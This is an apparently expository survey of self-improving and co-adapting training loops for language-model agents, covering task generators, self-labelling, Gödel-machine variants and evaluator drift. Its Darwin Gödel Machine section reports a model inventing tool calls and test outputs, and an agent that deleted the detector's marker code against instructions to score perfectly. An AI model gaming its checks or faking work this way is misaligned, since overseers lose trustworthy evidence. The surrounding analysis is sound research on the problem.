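
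Here *U* is an agent's average score on the task. Since nobody has the best possible agent, their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent to stand in for it. Both agents attempt each environment the generator builds. Each agent learns to raise its own score, and the generator's reward is the difference between the two scores. The table compares this reward with one for failure alone.

| Task | Current agent's score | Second agent's score | Reward for failure | Reward for regret |
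|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with no exit | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Maze that both agents have mastered | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maze that only the second agent usually solves | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Guessing a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An impossible task produces no regret, and so no reward for the generator, because the second agent fails it too. When the generator does earn a reward, the second agent's success shows that the task is possible and that the current agent has something to learn. In the experiments, PAIRED's agents did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random mazes or against a generator rewarded when the agent failed.

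The method takes more compute, because it trains a second agent and runs it on every task. It also depends on the second agent being better than the first at some tasks. A difficult but possible task that neither agent can yet solve has zero regret, the same as an impossible task. If the two agents learn the same things at the same speed, there is little regret for the generator to maximise. Zong and colleagues describe later methods that use regret to select from existing tasks, favouring those where the agent does worse than a stronger reference.

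Another option is to reward the task writer when the agent fails, then filter the tasks. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a Challenger to write tasks on which a Solver gets low scores from a learned judge. It then draws a large pool of these tasks, has the Solver answer each one several times, and trains the Solver only on the tasks with the most varied scores. If every answer to an impossible task gets about the same low score, the filter removes it. But the Challenger still earns a reward for such tasks, so the filter may discard a growing share of what it writes.

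### Building from what went wrong

A success rate shows how hard a task is but not what the agent did wrong. *CoEvolve* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks for three signs of weakness in the agent's attempts: failing a task it recently solved, succeeding on only some attempts at a task, and using a sequence of actions that rarely appears in training.

A separate language model reads each of these attempts, summarises the problem, and explores the same environment to find other things a user might ask for and how to do them. It then writes a new task with a proposed solution, which an agent carries out. CoEvolve adds the task to the training set if the solution works, or if it fails but still earns some reward from the environment. This check removes many impossible tasks, but the second condition lets in some that nobody has shown to be fully solvable.

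Yang and colleagues tested the method with a 4-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests the use of software tools.

| Training tasks | AppWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 26.5% |
| Fixed set written by a language model | 28.6% | 58.0% |
| New tasks from random exploration | 30.4% | 60.5% |
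| New tasks from the agent's weaknesses | 35.7% | 63.0% |

Most of the improvement came from having training tasks at all. Aiming new tasks at the agent's weaknesses, instead of exploring at random, added 5.4 points on AppWorld (about nine of 168 tasks) and 2.5 on BFCL (about five of 200). Leaving out tasks based on forgetting lowered the average by 4.2 points, about twice as much as leaving out tasks based on either of the other two signs of weakness.

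*SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) changes the help that the agent gets rather than the tasks. In one example, an agent has to find the price of a flight. It guesses the airport codes, gets an error saying that no route exists, and gives up. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives this attempt a zero, the same as any other failure. SEAL uses fixed rules to label what went wrong at each turn, such as a missing tool call or an incorrect final state. It uses these labels to add hints in later rounds for the most common types of failure, such as a hint to look up a missing prerequisite before retrying. It also uses them to multiply each attempt's advantage by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is higher for errors with a clear cause and an obvious repair.

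The weights can't help with a task on which every attempt fails, unless something like a hint lets the agent succeed occasionally. Hu and colleagues tested whether weights and hints work better together by switching each on and off, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 400 test tasks.

| | Same weight for every attempt | Weights based on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hints fixed | 34.75% | 35.50% |
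| Hints follow the agent's failures | 34.50% | 40.25% |

Each change made almost no difference alone, but together they added 5.5 points. This fits the explanation, but each figure comes from one training run, and the 5.0 points beyond the sum of the separate effects are only about one standard error if the four results are independent. SEAL beat ordinary training, which reached 30.75 percent, by 9.5 points, but about four of those points were already there with fixed hints and equal weights.

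The agent gets no hints during testing, so the gain can't come from easier tests. An advantage of changing the help instead of the tasks or the scoring is that the definition of success stays the same throughout.

### Revising the simulated user and the rewards

An agent that works with people trains mostly with simulated users. A language model playing the user may reveal information that the agent was supposed to ask for, or answer inconsistently from one conversation to the next. EAU's meta-agent, which edits the training setup, can replace some of these conversations with ones in which explicit rules determine the simulated user's every reply. It can then edit a rule to control, for example, how many facts the user reveals at a time. It can make all its edits without stopping the training run.

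Cai and colleagues tested EAU on ColBench, where the agent writes a Python function with a simulated colleague who knows what it should do. A 4-billion-parameter agent completed 60.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 20.0 percent for the same reinforcement learning without a meta-agent and 43.9 percent for the best earlier method. A meta-agent with only a general instruction to improve training reached 20.7 percent, so EAU's design matters a great deal. But that version lacked both the rule-based user and the detailed editing instructions, so the comparison doesn't show which of them was responsible. Mixing in the rule-based user without a meta-agent reached 21.3 percent. EAU could use up to five training runs, and Cai and colleagues did not match the total computation across methods.

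Their log of interventions in two ColBench runs shows how often a reasonable change goes wrong:

- A counter that enforced a minimum number of questions missed any turn in which the agent both asked and answered. This left 41 percent of conversations stuck, until a code repair fixed it.
- Letting the user reveal three facts at a time instead of one led it to give away the reference solution, so the meta-agent undid the change.
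- When the user volunteered information more often, the agent's success rate rose, but the share of turns in which it asked questions fell from 40 to 26 percent. The meta-agent undid this too, because the higher score hid a loss of the behaviour that the training was meant to teach.
- Cutting conversations from ten turns to six lowered the pass rate by 24.6 points, and restoring the limit recovered 17.7.

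The meta-agent also undid most of its other adjustments, and none that it kept clearly helped. Some effects were too small to detect, since one setting would have had to change the score by more than 22.8 points to stand out from the noise. The clearest improvement in this log is the repair to the counter, which did not depend on what the agent had learned. It is therefore unclear how much of EAU's gain comes from adapting to the agent.

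*RLAnything* (2026) changes tasks, policy and reward model together. Zong and colleagues note that it has done this for computer use, games and coding. The policy learns from the final outcome and from the reward model's scores for individual steps. When a task is too easy or too hard for the agent, a language model rewrites it using the reward model's comments on earlier attempts. Tasks of middling difficulty also help the reward model, because they produce both the good and bad attempts it needs to learn the difference. The drawback is that a training score could rise because the policy improved, the tasks got easier or the reward model began giving higher scores for the same work, so the designers need a test with fixed tasks and scoring.

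### When the answers may be wrong

A generated task needs a correct answer as well as the right difficulty. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no outside questions or answers. It starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them.

1. The Solver answers each new question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label.
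2. The Challenger's reward is $1 - 2\,|\hat p - \tfrac12|$, where $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the label, minus a penalty for questions too similar to others in the batch.
3. After training, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions. R-Zero keeps those on which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers match the label.
4. The Solver trains to produce the labels, and the cycle starts again.

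The share $\hat p$ measures how consistent the Solver's answers are, not how often they are correct. Suppose the correct answer is 15, but five of the Solver's ten answers are 12, three are 15 and two are something else. The most common answer, 12, becomes the label. The Challenger gets the full reward of 1, the question passes the filter, and training makes the wrong answer more likely. An ambiguous question that splits the Solver's answers evenly earns the same reward as a hard but well-written one. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) similarly criticizes the reward for measuring only the Solver's uncertainty.

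Even so, the loop improved the models at first. A 4-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 48.1, 48.4 and 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round. Across four models, scores were 1.5 to 4.9 points higher with questions from a trained Challenger than with questions from an untrained one. Removing the penalty for repetition lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average by 3.3 points. Removing the filter lowered it by 1.7 points and lowered the model's average on general reasoning tests by 4.5.

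Meanwhile, R-Zero's labels became less accurate. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) puts their accuracy at 79 percent at first and 63 percent by the third round, when more than a third of the labels rewarded the Solver for a wrong answer. In VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, label accuracy fell from 72 to 61 percent.

Some decline in label accuracy is expected, because a vote is less reliable on harder questions even if the Solver has improved. The Solver kept improving for three rounds while the labels got worse, so bad labels don't stop learning immediately. They may explain the later fall in the Solver's performance, but Huang and colleagues' results don't isolate the cause. Training on the same questions with correct answers would show how much of that fall comes from the labels.

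One response is to choose tasks that a computer can check, as Hillis did. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), which came out before R-Zero, a model writes and solves its own coding problems, and running the code provides the answers. But reliable answers aren't enough by themselves. In Huang and colleagues' comparison using the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero scored 49.9 on mathematics and Absolute Zero scored 46.4.

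*Program-Verified Self-Evolution* applies the idea to images. A model first describes an image as a list of separate claims, such as the colour of a mug or its position beside a book. A second model checks each claim, and training keeps the better descriptions. Templates then generate questions from a description and calculate the answers, so the labels no longer come from the Solver's own votes. Mistakes in the description or the check can still make those labels wrong.

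Other systems keep the vote but filter questions more strictly. *RISE* (2026) accepts a question only if the Solver's agreement falls within a set range and the question passes two other checks. This filtering can't catch a mistake that the Solver makes consistently and both checks miss.

For tasks with no single right answer, Chu and colleagues train J-Zero's judge on pairs of answers where they expect one to be better because of how it was produced. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's, since only the Solver has trained to answer. In another, an answer built from solutions to smaller subtasks should be better than one written in a single attempt. The expected order won't hold for every pair, but it doesn't depend on the judge's own mistakes. J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while R-Zero and another comparison method declined after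 two. However, J-Zero starts from an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, so some of its judge's ability did not come from the loop.

### Whether the gains carry over

When tasks change with the agent, its score on them no longer shows whether it is improving. GenEnv's simulator, for example, is designed to keep the success rate near 50 percent even as the agent improves. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, found that the Solver's training accuracy dropped sharply each time new questions arrived. Only tasks from outside the training loop can show progress, and the strongest evidence comes from environments unlike those used in training.

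| System | Trained on | Tested on | Before training | Comparison method | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, 7B | BFCL version 3 | Web search and memory tasks in version 4 | 9.2 | 10.3 | 12.7 |
| SEAL, 7B | BFCL version 3 | Customer service in τ²-bench | 16.1 | 17.2 | 20.8 |
| CoEvolve, 4B | AppWorld | BFCL version 3 | 26.5 | not reported | 45.0 |
| CoEvolve, 4B | BFCL version 3 | AppWorld | 16.7 | not reported | 19.0 |
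| EAU, 4B | Other user-centred tasks | Clarifying a user's intentions | 1.66 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
| EAU, 4B | Other user-centred tasks | A guessing game | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| R-Zero, 4B | Its own mathematics questions | General reasoning | 26.3 | 28.5 | 31.2 |

The comparison method for SEAL and EAU is ordinary reinforcement learning. For R-Zero, it uses questions from an untrained Challenger. EAU's scores are average rewards, and the others are percentages.

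All the systems improved on their starting models, but the comparison method often achieved part of the same gain. On the guessing game, it achieved all of EAU's gain. CoEvolve's 18.5-point improvement on BFCL is the largest in the table, but without a comparison we can't tell whether changing the tasks helped or any training on AppWorld would have done the same. SEAL provides better evidence that changing the tasks helps, since its gains over the starting model were three to four times those of ordinary training. But its scores are still low and come from one training run.

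These new environments also have a lot in common with the old ones. SEAL's agent meets unfamiliar tools but calls them in much the same way, and EAU's agent meets a different language model playing the user, but never a real person. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), finds that methods for checking whether a generated environment works correctly are well established. Much less research has been done on measuring its diversity, complexity and similarity to the real situation.

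## Letting a system revise how it is improved

In most of the loops described so far, people decided in advance how the agent would change. GenEnv, for example, used a fixed target success rate of 50 percent, and its simulator could not switch to 30 percent even if that would have taught the agent more. A few systems can also edit the update mechanism itself.

Zong and colleagues divide an update mechanism into five decisions. The table applies them to the coding agent from earlier.

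| Decision | Options for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| What to change | The weights, the prompt, the tools or the bug reports |
| When to change it | After every batch, after a failure or when progress stops |
| How to produce a new version | A GRPO update, or another model's edits to the harness |
| Where to do this | Old projects in an isolated test environment, or live projects |
| How to judge the result | Software tests, a reward model or the project's maintainers |

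In an ordinary training run, all five decisions are fixed before training begins. Zong and colleagues note that gains from co-adaptation tend to shrink as a system approaches a plateau, and suggest that a system able to revise these decisions might get past it.

### Proving that an edit helps

The strictest way to judge an edit is to demand a proof that it will help. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after finding such a proof. According to Schmidhuber's retrospective *2006* (2007), the machine starts with axioms describing its hardware and code, any available information about its environment, and a utility function, which is a user's formal definition of success. A proof searcher then works through pairs of proofs and programs until it finds a proof that switching to the program would increase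 utility. The searcher is part of the machine's code, so the machine may replace or delete it if it can prove that doing so helps.

*Goedel Machines* shows that a Gödel machine's rewrites of its own code are globally optimal according to its utility function, subject to Gödel's limits on what formal systems can prove. But the proof doesn't establish that the user chose the right function. It also doesn't show that the machine can now solve tasks that were previously beyond its resources, a distinction that *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) draws.

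In practice, useful proofs are almost impossible to find. For example, a new testing tool might help or hinder a coding agent, depending on the agent's task and how its model was trained, and nobody knows how to derive the effect from axioms.

### Testing edits instead

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which starts with a single simple one, and repeats three steps:

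1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a sample of coding tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks used to test it, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. It had gained a more precise editing tool and a routine for making several attempts and choosing the best. Two of its ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

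Scores on the tasks that guide a search tend to overstate the gain. Performance rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark.

The method assumes that as an agent gets better at coding tasks, it also gets better at rewriting itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having the original agent write every edit. This version of the method improved at first and then levelled off, so the later agents seem to have been better editors than the original. The model's weights, the benchmark and the rules for choosing parent agents stayed the same throughout.

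A second experiment tried to correct a fault in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, including the output of tests it had never run. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log at every real tool call, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a call. Each agent attempted three tasks, and its score was the average across them. On each task it could earn one point for not inventing calls and a second for actually using tools.

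One descendant scored 1.67 without cheating. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, although it had been instructed to leave the markers alone. The detector therefore found nothing, but the original problem remained.

The detector never changed, and the agents could not see it. Hiding it helped, since cheating was more common when agents could see it. But the detector relied on markers from code that the agents could edit. Freezing an evaluator therefore isn't enough to prevent cheating if the agent controls the evidence that the evaluator uses.

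The Huxley Gödel Machine keeps the tests but chooses parents differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the idea to the biologist Huxley's notion of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, so the search pools the results of the whole clade:

$$\text{CMP}(a) = \frac{S_a^C}{S_a^C + F_a^C}$$

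CMP stands for clade metaproductivity, and $S_a^C$ and $F_a^C$ are the successes and failures of agent *a* and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks, but its children pass only 10 of 40. Agent B passes 8 of 20, and its children pass 28 of 40. A's own score is higher, 60 percent to 40, but B's clade has passed 60 percent of its tasks and A's clade only 37 percent, so the Huxley machine would usually build on B.

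Iacob and colleagues point out that a search with access to the exact value of this quantity could implement the original Gödel machine, provided the standard of success never changed. A real search has only the results so far, which give little information about a new agent with no descendants.

### Making the editor editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent both solves the tasks and edits its own code. That works when the task is coding, but an agent that gets better at reviewing papers doesn't necessarily get better at programming. The system also uses a fixed, hand-written procedure to turn test logs into instructions for the next edit.

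In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put a task agent and a meta-agent into one program and let the meta-agent rewrite all of it, including itself. They tested the system on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and on writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The scores are medians of five runs on held-out tasks.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
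|---|---|---|
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, customised by hand for each task | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents with the meta-agent frozen | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The zeros for paper review are misleading, since random guessing would get about half of these decisions right. The first agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the rise to 0.71 came from learning the format. The system's lead over the hand-customised version was not statistically significant, but the system matched that version without anyone rewriting its instructions for each task.

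A further experiment gives better evidence that the editor, or meta-agent, had improved. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the earlier runs and applied them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta-agent and let it generate 50 new task agents. The best of these improved on the starting agent by a median of 0.63. The median improvement was 0.62 when only the meta-agent was transferred, 0.10 when only the task agent was, and zero when neither was. The transferred meta-agents had acquired code for tracking scores over time and a memory of which changes had worked.

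This advantage was mostly a head start. After 200 rounds of editing themselves, hyperagents transferred from other tasks reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, they kept the model, tasks, evaluation and choice of parents fixed, partly for stability and safety.

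### Updating the harness and the weights together

All these systems leave the model's weights alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessX*, argue that this eventually limits them, because a harness can't supply reasoning ability that the model lacks. Training under a fixed harness has the opposite problem: it can't strengthen skills that the harness never gives the model a chance to use. Their system updates both from the same attempts:

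1. The agent attempts the tasks, and a fixed verifier scores the results.
2. The attempts go into a shared store that holds the last four rounds.
3. A separate model reads them and proposes a change to the harness. A gate rejects the change if a previously solved task now fails.
4. GRPO updates the weights, comparing attempts at the same task even if they used different versions of the harness.

If an agent fails a question under the old harness but answers it correctly under a new one with a search tool, the successful attempt gets a positive advantage, so the model learns to repeat what it did with the tool. Editing the harness gives training more varied behaviour to compare without requiring extra attempts, which usually take more compute than any other part of the process.

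With a 9-billion-parameter model, the best success rate on GAIA, a set of research questions, rose from 37.4 percent with harness edits alone to 41.7 percent with harness edits and weight training. On WebShop it rose from 49 to 54 percent. Each gain amounts to four or five tasks out of about a hundred, and the agent was tested on the same tasks that had guided its updates. The experiment never trained the weights with the harness frozen, so it doesn't test what harness edits add to training.

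*HarnessX* also shows how a gate can miss gradual damage. The gate counts a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. If the chance of success on each attempt falls from 90 to 60 percent, the task still passes 84 percent of the time. In one run on simulated customer service for a telecoms company, the system added similar reminders to the harness in five consecutive rounds. Compliance with the company's rules rose from 89.5 to 100 percent, then fell to 94.7 percent as the reminders began to conflict. A sixth reminder cut it to 80.7 percent, and the system took two more rounds to recover.

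### What these systems still can't change

| System | What it can edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, including its editing tools | Weights, benchmark, choice of parents |
| Huxley Gödel Machine | The agent's code, including its editing tools | Weights, benchmark, the clade rule for choosing parents |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta-agent | Weights, tasks, evaluation, choice of parents |
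| HarnessX | The harness and the weights | The model that proposes edits, tasks, verifier, gate |

Zong and colleagues' third stage is meta co-evolution, in which parts that already co-adapt revise how they do so. *Hyperagents* comes closest to revising its own update mechanism. It revises how it edits itself, but its tasks and evaluation don't change in response, and Zong and colleagues call it a precursor to meta co-evolution. They also call *SIA*, which chooses between updating the harness and updating the weights, a precursor.

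HarnessX falls short for a different reason. Its model and harness can influence each other through the shared attempts, but they count as one agent under Zong and colleagues' definition, and the procedure for updating them never changes. Zong and colleagues consider the Red Queen Gödel Machine a step further because its agents and evaluators develop together and its meta-agent uses feedback from both.

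The fixed parts limit what these systems can change, but they also keep scores comparable from one round to the next.

### Agents that train models

An agent could also rewrite the code that trains its own model. Zhang and colleagues envisage this in *Darwin Gödel Machine* but leave it to future work because training a model takes so much computation.

Researchers have begun to test agents on training other models. In the 24-hour experiments by Xiao and colleagues, language models could improve an agent by training its model or rewriting its harness. Zong and colleagues point to PostTrainBench, which tests whether an agent can, without human help, carry out the stages of training that follow a language model's initial training.

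If a model helps improve one training run and the resulting model helps improve the next, the models and the training process can co-adapt.

### Faster search towards a wrong target

Better editors and more computing power speed up the search for improvements. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a model from evolutionary biology to examine what happens when the evaluator guiding a fast search is wrong.

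In their model, each individual in a population chooses one of two actions. The environment is in one of two states, the same for everyone, and the first state occurs with probability *p*. Only individuals whose action suits the state leave offspring. A group in which everyone always picks the likelier action will eventually die out, when the other state occurs. Long-run growth is fastest when the share choosing the first action, *f*, equals *p*. For any other share, the growth lost per generation is

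$$R_p(f) = p\ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Lo and Zhao call this growth regret. It is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the group's behaviour.

In the baseline example, *p* changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves as if *p* were 0.6, and the rest start at 0.4. In each generation, the rest generate *n* variants of their behaviour, each of which closes a random share of the gap to the evaluator's target, up to half. The evaluator keeps the closest variant, and learning then closes 10 percent of the remaining gap. Natural selection also continues, so the better-adapted group leaves more offspring. With the correct target and one variant per generation, the population eliminates 99 percent of its regret in about six generations, compared with 145 under selection alone.

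Theorem 5 replaces the correct target with a wrong one, $\tilde p$, and has three parts:

- By the evaluator's measure, the searching group's regret falls as fast as it would with the correct target, and more variants make it fall faster.
- The group's true regret settles at $R_p(\tilde p)$, which is above zero however many variants it generates.
- The population's true regret eventually falls to zero, because the individuals that were right from the start leave more offspring. But the long-run rate of this correction is only $2R_p(\tilde p)$ per generation.

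Suppose the true optimum is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.5. With one variant, the regret that the evaluator measures shrinks at a rate of 0.82 per generation, which halves it in less than one generation. Ten variants raise the rate to 1.43. Either way, the group ends up at 0.5, with a true regret of

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.020$$

Selection then reduces the population's regret at a rate of 0.040 per generation, which halves it in about 17 generations.

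| Evaluator's target | Searching group's final regret | Generations for selection to halve the population's regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.020 | 17 |
| 0.55 | 0.005 | 68 |
| 0.59 | 0.0002 | about 1,670 |

Selection corrects an evaluator more slowly as its error shrinks. Close to the optimum, regret is proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error makes the correction about four times slower. A small error does little harm in each generation, so it takes a long time to show up in the results.

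These halving times apply only once the correct group is common. If that group started as one in 10,000 of the population, it would need about 450 generations to grow to half the population with a target of 0.5, and about 1,800 with a target of 0.55.

True performance can improve at first even when the target is wrong. With a target of 0.5, the searching group's true regret falls from 0.081 to 0.020 and then stops improving. With a target of 0.7, the group would pass the true optimum after about three generations and keep going, finishing with a regret of 0.023. Its true performance would rise and then fall while the evaluator's scores improved steadily. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same pattern with fixed reward models.

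The correction in the third part of the theorem requires some individuals that already behave correctly and selection based on real outcomes. Without any correct individuals at the start, the population in the model would never recover. Many training loops lack both conditions, but a team could approximate them by keeping independently trained agents and choosing among them by how well they do in actual use. The agent in the model also has little control over its own improvement, since it chooses only how many variants to generate.

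Lo and Zhao's evaluator also stays fixed, so the target remains at 0.5 however the agent behaves. In a co-adapting loop, the target could move. New human labels might bring it closer to 0.6, while training the evaluator on the agent's own mistakes might move it further away.

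## How a coupled loop moves away from its intended goal

An evaluator that learns from the agent it scores keeps changing, and where it ends up depends on what else it learns from. Two simple update rules are enough that it can move away from the designers' goal, and take the agent with it, without any planning or deception by the agent.

### A model with two numbers

Suppose one number, *p*, describes the policy's behaviour, such as how much evidence it gives for each claim in a report. The evaluator gives its highest score to reports with an amount *e*, and the designers want an amount *g*. In each round, both numbers change:

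$$\begin{aligned}
p_{t+1} &= p_t + a\,(e_t - p_t) \\
e_{t+1} &= e_t + b\,(p_t - e_t) + c\,(g - e_t)
\end{aligned}$$

This illustration doesn't describe any particular system. Training moves the policy a fraction *a* of the way towards what the evaluator favours. Retraining moves the evaluator a fraction *b* of the way towards what the policy already does, because an evaluator trained mostly on the policy's reports may come to treat their patterns as normal. When the policy and evaluator share weights, as in single-adapter drift, training one can also move the other directly. The anchor, such as a fixed set of human labels, pulls the evaluator a fraction *c* of the way towards the goal.

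Without an anchor, *c* is zero. The quantity *bp* + *ae* then never changes, because whatever the policy's move adds to it, the evaluator's move takes away. The gap between the two shrinks every round until they meet at

$$p = e = \frac{b\,p_0 + a\,e_0}{a + b}$$

The goal *g* doesn't appear in this formula, so the meeting point depends only on where the policy and evaluator start and how fast each moves. The table shows a policy that starts at 0 and an evaluator that starts at 0.8, with *g* = 1, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1.

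| Round | Policy | Evaluator | Gap between them | Evaluator's distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.720 | 0.320 | 0.280 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.688 | 0.128 | 0.312 |
| 3 | 0.624 | 0.675 | 0.051 | 0.325 |
| Eventually | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 |

If the team had frozen the evaluator, the policy would have ended at 0.8. The shortfall is easy to miss because the policy does improve in every round, and its agreement with the evaluator keeps rising.

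Learning from the policy can also improve the evaluator. If the policy had started at 1.0, the two would have met at 0.833, which is better than 0.8. In this model, retraining an evaluator on the policy's outputs with no other evidence helps only if the policy starts on the same side of the evaluator as the goal, which here means above 0.8.

With any anchor, however weak, both numbers stop changing only at the goal, but they reach it slowly. With *c* = 0.05, the evaluator's accuracy first falls from 0.80 to 0.71 in three rounds. It takes 13 rounds to recover its original accuracy, and the policy takes 15 to pass 0.8. A team that compared the two designs after five rounds would wrongly conclude that freezing the evaluator was better.

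An anchor also has to compete with other influences. Labellers may slightly prefer long reports, for example, or the team may tend to keep lenient evaluators. (An agent with an incentive to steer its own reward would be another such influence.) If a constant push *d* moves the evaluator each round, the two settle where the push and the anchor balance:

$$e - g = \frac{d}{c}$$

With *c* = 0.05, a push of −0.01 per round leaves both the agent and the evaluator at 0.8, so the anchor no longer gives any advantage over a frozen evaluator. Doubling the anchor's pull would halve the error. Without an anchor, any push keeps the two from ever settling. The same push of −0.01 eventually moves both about 0.008 further from the goal each round, but they stay within 0.017 of each other, so the agent's scores look nearly perfect throughout.

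Real goals have many dimensions, and an anchor may act on only some of them. If no label measures whether a report respects people's privacy, then *c* is zero for privacy, no matter how many labels measure accuracy.

### Cycling and other failures of competition

The model assumes that the policy and evaluator move towards each other. In adversarial training they push in opposite directions, and this can send them round in circles. To see how, let *x* be how much too long the policy's answers are, with a negative value if they are too short. Let *y* be the bonus that the evaluator gives for length. The policy's reward from length is then *xy*, and its training raises this product. The evaluator's training lowers it, by marking down whatever the policy currently does:

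$$x_{t+1} = x_t + h\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - h\,x_t$$

If both numbers were zero, neither side could gain by changing, and the answers would be the right length. But the updates don't lead there. When answers are too long, the evaluator starts to penalise length, so the answers shrink until they are too short. The evaluator then penalises brevity, and the answers grow again. With *h* = 0.1, a full cycle takes 63 rounds. Since $x^2 + y^2$ grows by a factor of $1 + h^2$ each round, each cycle is 37 percent wider than the last.

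If the two sides update in turn, the cycle stays about the same size, but a weak anchor makes it shrink. For example, if the evaluator also moves 2 percent of the way back to zero each round, as it might with some labelled examples of the right length, the distance from the solution halves about every 138 rounds.

Researchers who evolve populations of programs against each other have long known about cycling. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, compares it to rock-paper-scissors and describes several other failures. In one of these, disengagement, one side becomes so strong that it wins every contest. The contests then no longer distinguish the better members of either population from the worse ones, so selection stops and both populations change at random. This is the evolutionary version of a GRPO group in which every attempt gets the same score. Cartlidge's remedy, inspired by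 parasites that do limited harm to their hosts, reduces the reward for winning too often. GenEnv's target success rate of 50 percent does much the same for a task generator.

Overspecialisation is success against only a narrow range of opponents. In Cartlidge's example, one population of tennis players learns to hit the ball ever harder because its opponents have slow reactions. The players gain power at the expense of accuracy and stamina, and lose to anyone with an all-round game. A policy can likewise overspecialise in exploiting one weakness of one evaluator. A common countermeasure divides the point for beating an opponent among all the players that beat it. If ten players beat the same opponent, each gets a tenth of a point, but a player that is the only one to beat an opponent gets the whole point, so unusual skills survive.

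Two sides can also settle into a stable arrangement that is good for neither. Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack discussed this in 1998 as a mediocre stable state. Suppose an agent cites sources that don't support its claims, and its evaluator checks only that each claim has a citation. If the agent alone starts checking its sources, it finds fewer usable ones and its score falls. The evaluator can't fix the problem alone either, because if it becomes strict, it fails every report and its scores no longer distinguish better reports from worse ones. Both would have to change together to improve, and the loop doesn't reward them for doing so.

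An ordinary graph of scores won't reveal any of these failures. Cartlidge points out that a rising score may mean that one side has improved, that the other has got worse, or that both have got worse at different rates. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, find that a difference between a player's perceived performance and its performance on an external measure can contribute to cycling and failure. *Coevolutionary Statics* attributes both collusion and mediocre stable states to a lack of objective information. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) similarly traces cycling, forgetting and collapse in training to the lack of a reference that is stable but keeps improving. In the two-number model, all of these problems come from *c* being at or near zero.

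### Agents that drift through their own history

Language-model agents can drift without being retrained, because a record of past actions and rewards in the prompt influences what they do next. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use the title of their paper, *Alignment Tipping Process*, to name an agent's shift from the behaviour it learned in training towards whatever has recently earned it rewards.

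In one single-agent test, the agent can solve a mathematics problem by running code, which subtracts 0.7 units from its reward, or by reasoning alone, which subtracts 0.2. A correct answer earns 1.2 on a simple problem and 5.0 on a complex one. Running code therefore increases the expected reward on a complex problem if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points, but on a simple problem it must raise that chance by more than about 42 points. The best strategy is to reason alone on most simple problems and run code on complex ones where it helps.

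Han and colleagues tested each agent on complex problems as they increased the number of simple problems in its history from zero to five. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, two versions of it that they had trained to use code, and GPT-4.1-mini.

| Model | Used code, no history | Used code, after five rounds | Correct, no history | Correct, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
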